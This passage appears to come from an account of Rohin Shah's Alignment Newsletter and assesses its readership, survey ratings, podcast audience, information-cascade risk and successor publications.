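These figures leave out everyone who read the issues on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or Twitter, or in Xiaohu Zhu's Mandarin translation. Shah hoped the translation would bring in more Chinese AI researchers, but it is unclear how many people used it.

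### Who they were

Shah was surprised to have 889 subscribers. He estimated that technical safety researchers and people working on AI strategy and policy would account for only 100 to 200 of them, even if most people in those groups had subscribed.

To find out who the others were, he picked 25 subscribers at random and looked them up. He had met eight of them and heard of two more. He sorted them roughly as follows:

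| Category | People |
|---|---|
| Researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk | 6 |
| Could not easily find | 5 |
| Existential risk community | 4 |
| Students | 3 |
| People interested in AI and existential risk | 3 |
| AI researchers sympathetic to concerns about existential risk | 2 |
| People involved with AI startups | 2 |

(Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.) Shah was most struck by how hard it was to work out why people he didn't know had subscribed.

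The sample fits his estimate fairly well. Four of the 25 people in it were from the existential risk community, which would scale to about 140 people on the whole list, or about 210 if the two sympathetic AI researchers are included. But the sample is very small, and not everyone in that community does research.

A reader suggested that many of the rest might be people hoping to enter the field. The reader estimated the effective altruism community at about 10,000 people, based on the number who answer its annual survey. About 16% of respondents considered AI risk a top priority, which the reader rounded up to 2,000 people, and perhaps half of those, or about 1,000, might be considering a career in the field. Shah found this roughly plausible, but from his own experience he would have guessed that only 100 to 200 people were trying to enter.

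Some commenters on Shah's first-year review were outsiders. One was a second-year college student who looked up whatever the summaries left unclear. Shah had joked that people might subscribe to feel part of an elite group, and the student admitted this might be true of them so far. Another reader wasn't seriously involved in AI research and didn't understand most issues in detail, but wanted to be able to catch up from the archive in a few years. Shah thought skimmers probably far outnumbered thorough readers, but he gave skimmers little weight in judging the newsletter because he didn't think he was adding much value for them.

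### The 2021 reader survey

Shah surveyed his readers in spring 2021 and got 66 responses, equal to less than 3% of subscribers. At least one was a duplicate. Shah judged from the names some respondents gave that people working in the field were overrepresented. People who dislike a newsletter also tend not to fill in its surveys, so the ratings are probably higher than the whole readership would have given.

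Respondents chose from five answers, which ran from "Useless" to "This is amazing!", and Shah converted these to a scale of 1 to 5.

| Part of the newsletter | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Newsletter overall | 4.47 |
| Regular summaries | 4.27 |
| Highlights | 4.02 |
| Opinions | 3.95 |
| Source of interesting things to read | 3.91 |
| Long summaries (a whole issue on one topic) | 3.88 |

The newsletter as a whole scored higher than any of its parts. Shah thought this made sense, since people will subscribe if they value just one or two parts, and those differ from person to person. The low score for long summaries surprised him because readers had told him, without his asking, that they especially liked them. He decided to write somewhat fewer. Readers liked the opinions, which he had called probably the key feature of the newsletter, but they liked the ordinary summaries more.

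When Shah asked what people got out of the newsletter, by far the most common answer was that it helped them keep up with the field, especially work that did not appear on the Alignment Forum. A commenter on the first-year review had said they didn't know how they would find all the new papers and posts without it. This is the best direct evidence that the newsletter spread research, though it comes from people who liked it enough to answer.

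### The 2022 survey of alignment resources

A survey in June and July 2022 compared the newsletter with other ways of learning about alignment. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, ran it with help from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). He kept his name off it and had other people promote it so that respondents wouldn't go easy on his show.

This is almost certainly the survey that Shah advertised in #172. That notice and the public call for responses, *quick survey on ai alignment resources*, both mention an unnamed outside collaborator working with CEA, and the dates match. Some respondents therefore probably came from the newsletter or Miles's recording of it, so the sample may overrepresent its readers.

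Respondents saw a list of 24 resources, including books, courses, talks and podcasts. They selected those they had spent more than 30 minutes on and rated how useful each had been, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Filan multiplied each resource's average rating by the number of people who rated it and called the result total usefulness. Dividing the total by the average therefore gives the number of people who had used a resource.

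| Group | Average usefulness of the newsletter | Total usefulness | Implied number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 2.5 or less | 117 | About 47 or more |
| Trying to enter the field | About 2.7 or less | 76 | About 28 or more |
| Spend time solving alignment problems | 2.6 | 42 | 16 |
| Paid to do technical alignment research | 3.2 | 19 or less | 6 or fewer |

The newsletter came fifth in total usefulness among all respondents and second among people trying to enter the field. Paid researchers gave it the second-highest average of any resource, behind AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers do research in teams, though that average depends on about six people. Paid researchers were fairly likely to recommend the newsletter to colleagues, but it was not among their top five recommendations for newcomers, where Miles's videos ranked second. This is roughly what one would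 expect of a publication written for researchers.

In a comment on the results, the author, almost certainly Shah, calculated that at most 6 of the 30 paid researchers had used the newsletter, and 16 of the 51 people who spent time on alignment problems. He called these numbers "pretty low" and counted them against the theory that the newsletter would have its effect mainly by helping people who work on alignment keep up with the field. He also noted that it probably took less time than some of the resources ranked above it, so it might still have been good value for the time spent.

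The true shares were probably higher. A fault in the survey ruined the ratings of anyone who went back and changed an answer, so only 99 of the 139 people who described themselves left usable ratings. The groups of 30 and 51 must come from the 139, because another group in the same list has 109 members, more than the 99. If the fault affected every group equally, the newsletter had reached about 28% of the roughly 21 paid researchers who left usable ratings, and about 44% of the roughly 36 people working on alignment problems who did. Without this correction, only about 9 of the 30 paid researchers would have had half an hour of conversation with researchers at conferences, which also seems oddly low.

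Even so, this is far below what Shah believed in 2019, when he wrote that "nearly everyone in the field is reading the newsletter". With only six people out of 21, the true share could easily be anything from a tenth to a half, but it is very unlikely to be nearly all. The five-month gap before #172 explains little of the difference, since the survey asked whether people had ever spent half an hour on the newsletter, and reading two issues would have been enough. Shah's claim may have been closer to the truth in 2019, when the field was smaller and he knew many of the people in it. His random sample is consistent with most of them having subscribed. By 2022, the field had presumably gained many researchers who never became regular readers.

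### Whether it was worth the time

In 2019, Shah thought the newsletter was probably worth the extra hours it took him, mostly because it got technical researchers to follow a wider range of subfields. He was confident that it also improved his reputation, but said that this alone would not have justified the time.

His evidence for the main benefit was that people in the field kept thanking him, so he reasoned that they must have been getting something from it. He admitted that he didn't have a good idea what that was, and thought there was a non-negligible chance that he would change his mind if he knew. He was just as uncertain two years later.

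The lack of comments particularly bothered Shah. Apart from one colleague at CHAI, someone commented on the content only about once every three or four weeks. He thought this might mean that what he wrote was reasonable, since people on the internet usually point out mistakes. But if he was only telling readers what they already believed, he wasn't achieving much. He thought it most likely that he was telling them things they hadn't known but immediately agreed with, and he suspected that people don't learn much that way. One reader suggested that there were few comments because most people read the newsletter by email and would never see a comment left on the forum.

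Robin Chauhan, who hosts the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL, recommended the newsletter to his audience. But he told Shah on the show that when he first heard of the newsletter, he hadn't really appreciated why alignment mattered. Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* changed his mind. Chauhan is only one person, but the newsletter mostly took the case for alignment research for granted, so it probably persuaded few people who didn't already accept it.

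### The risk of an information cascade

Shah thought an information cascade was the only possible harm important enough to consider. Many researchers might believe something because they read it in the newsletter, then become more confident when they notice that others believe it too, even though they are all relying on the same source.

Shah was not too worried, because each issue contained so much that some readers were bound to forget any particular idea. Only big ideas that he repeated often could spread this way. Even his opposition to Yudkowsky and Bostrom's view of AI risk did not seem to have become dominant, since that view was still common among researchers. He also doubted that researchers would adopt a whole way of thinking just because their colleagues had, though he conceded that they might give their colleagues' opinions too much weight.

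A reader argued that the newsletter was fairly safe because it clearly separated Shah's opinions from the papers' claims. Shah replied that journalism does this too, and people still believe journalists uncritically. He worried mainly about researchers reading outside their specialty, who would be less able to spot an error. The reader's other point, that people in this field are unusually alert to cascades, reassured him more, but he wasn't confident it was enough.

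As a remedy, the reader suggested that several people write opinions, ideally on the same paper. Zach and Shah did this in #170, but by then Shah was again writing most of the newsletter himself, which made it more likely to pass on one person's errors. However, the 2022 survey suggests that most paid researchers weren't reading it. They can't have picked up a belief from it directly, and their absence also limits how much good it can have done.

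### The podcast's audience

In the Machine Ethics podcast's *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles*, Miles called the audio edition "a little podcast". His name might have brought in listeners, since his main YouTube channel had 145,000 subscribers in March 2024, according to The AGI Show's *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles (YouTube host)*. But those people had subscribed to his own videos, and the podcast had a separate channel.

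The podcast's public numbers are tiny and don't show how many people listened. Shah's listing on Podbean has 18 followers, but that wouldn't include anyone listening through Apple, Spotify or YouTube. On Apple Podcasts, his listing had five ratings in February 2026, with an average of 5 out of 5. Most listeners never rate a podcast, so there were certainly more than five.

The podcast still appears in Apple's charts from time to time. My Podcast Data lists it at number 51 among British technology news shows on 1 May 2026, 71 the next day and 87 the day after. It had similar three-day runs in November 2025 and February 2026. By then, no new episode had come out for more than three years. Apple's charts respond to recent activity, and this is a narrow category in one country, so a few people following the show on the same day could probably produce such a run. The rankings don't show how many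 people listened while Miles was recording.

Testimony from listeners is just as scarce. One person commented on Shah's first-year review that "reading (or listening to)" the issues had been an extremely good use of time. The review came out in April 2019, months before the first known recording, so this person either commented late or used software that read the text aloud. The 2022 survey listed the newsletter and Miles's videos but not the podcast, so a listener could only tick one of those or neither.

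### What took its place

Other publications now do part of what the newsletter did. In #167, in October 2021, Shah recommended the new *ML Safety Newsletter* by Dan Hendrycks, his former contributor, which was intended to cover experimental safety research for the wider machine learning community. Shah had no time to read all those papers and thought Hendrycks would explain them much better. In 2022, survey respondents working on alignment rated the two newsletters about equally useful, but it is unclear whether Hendrycks's is still active in 2026. For an overview of the field, researchers can now use a large index of active research agendas. Its compilers began it in 2023 because the existing overviews were mostly too old, and it has a 2025 edition. The index covers far more work than Shah could, but mostly as links and short notes, so it doesn't replace his explanations of individual papers.
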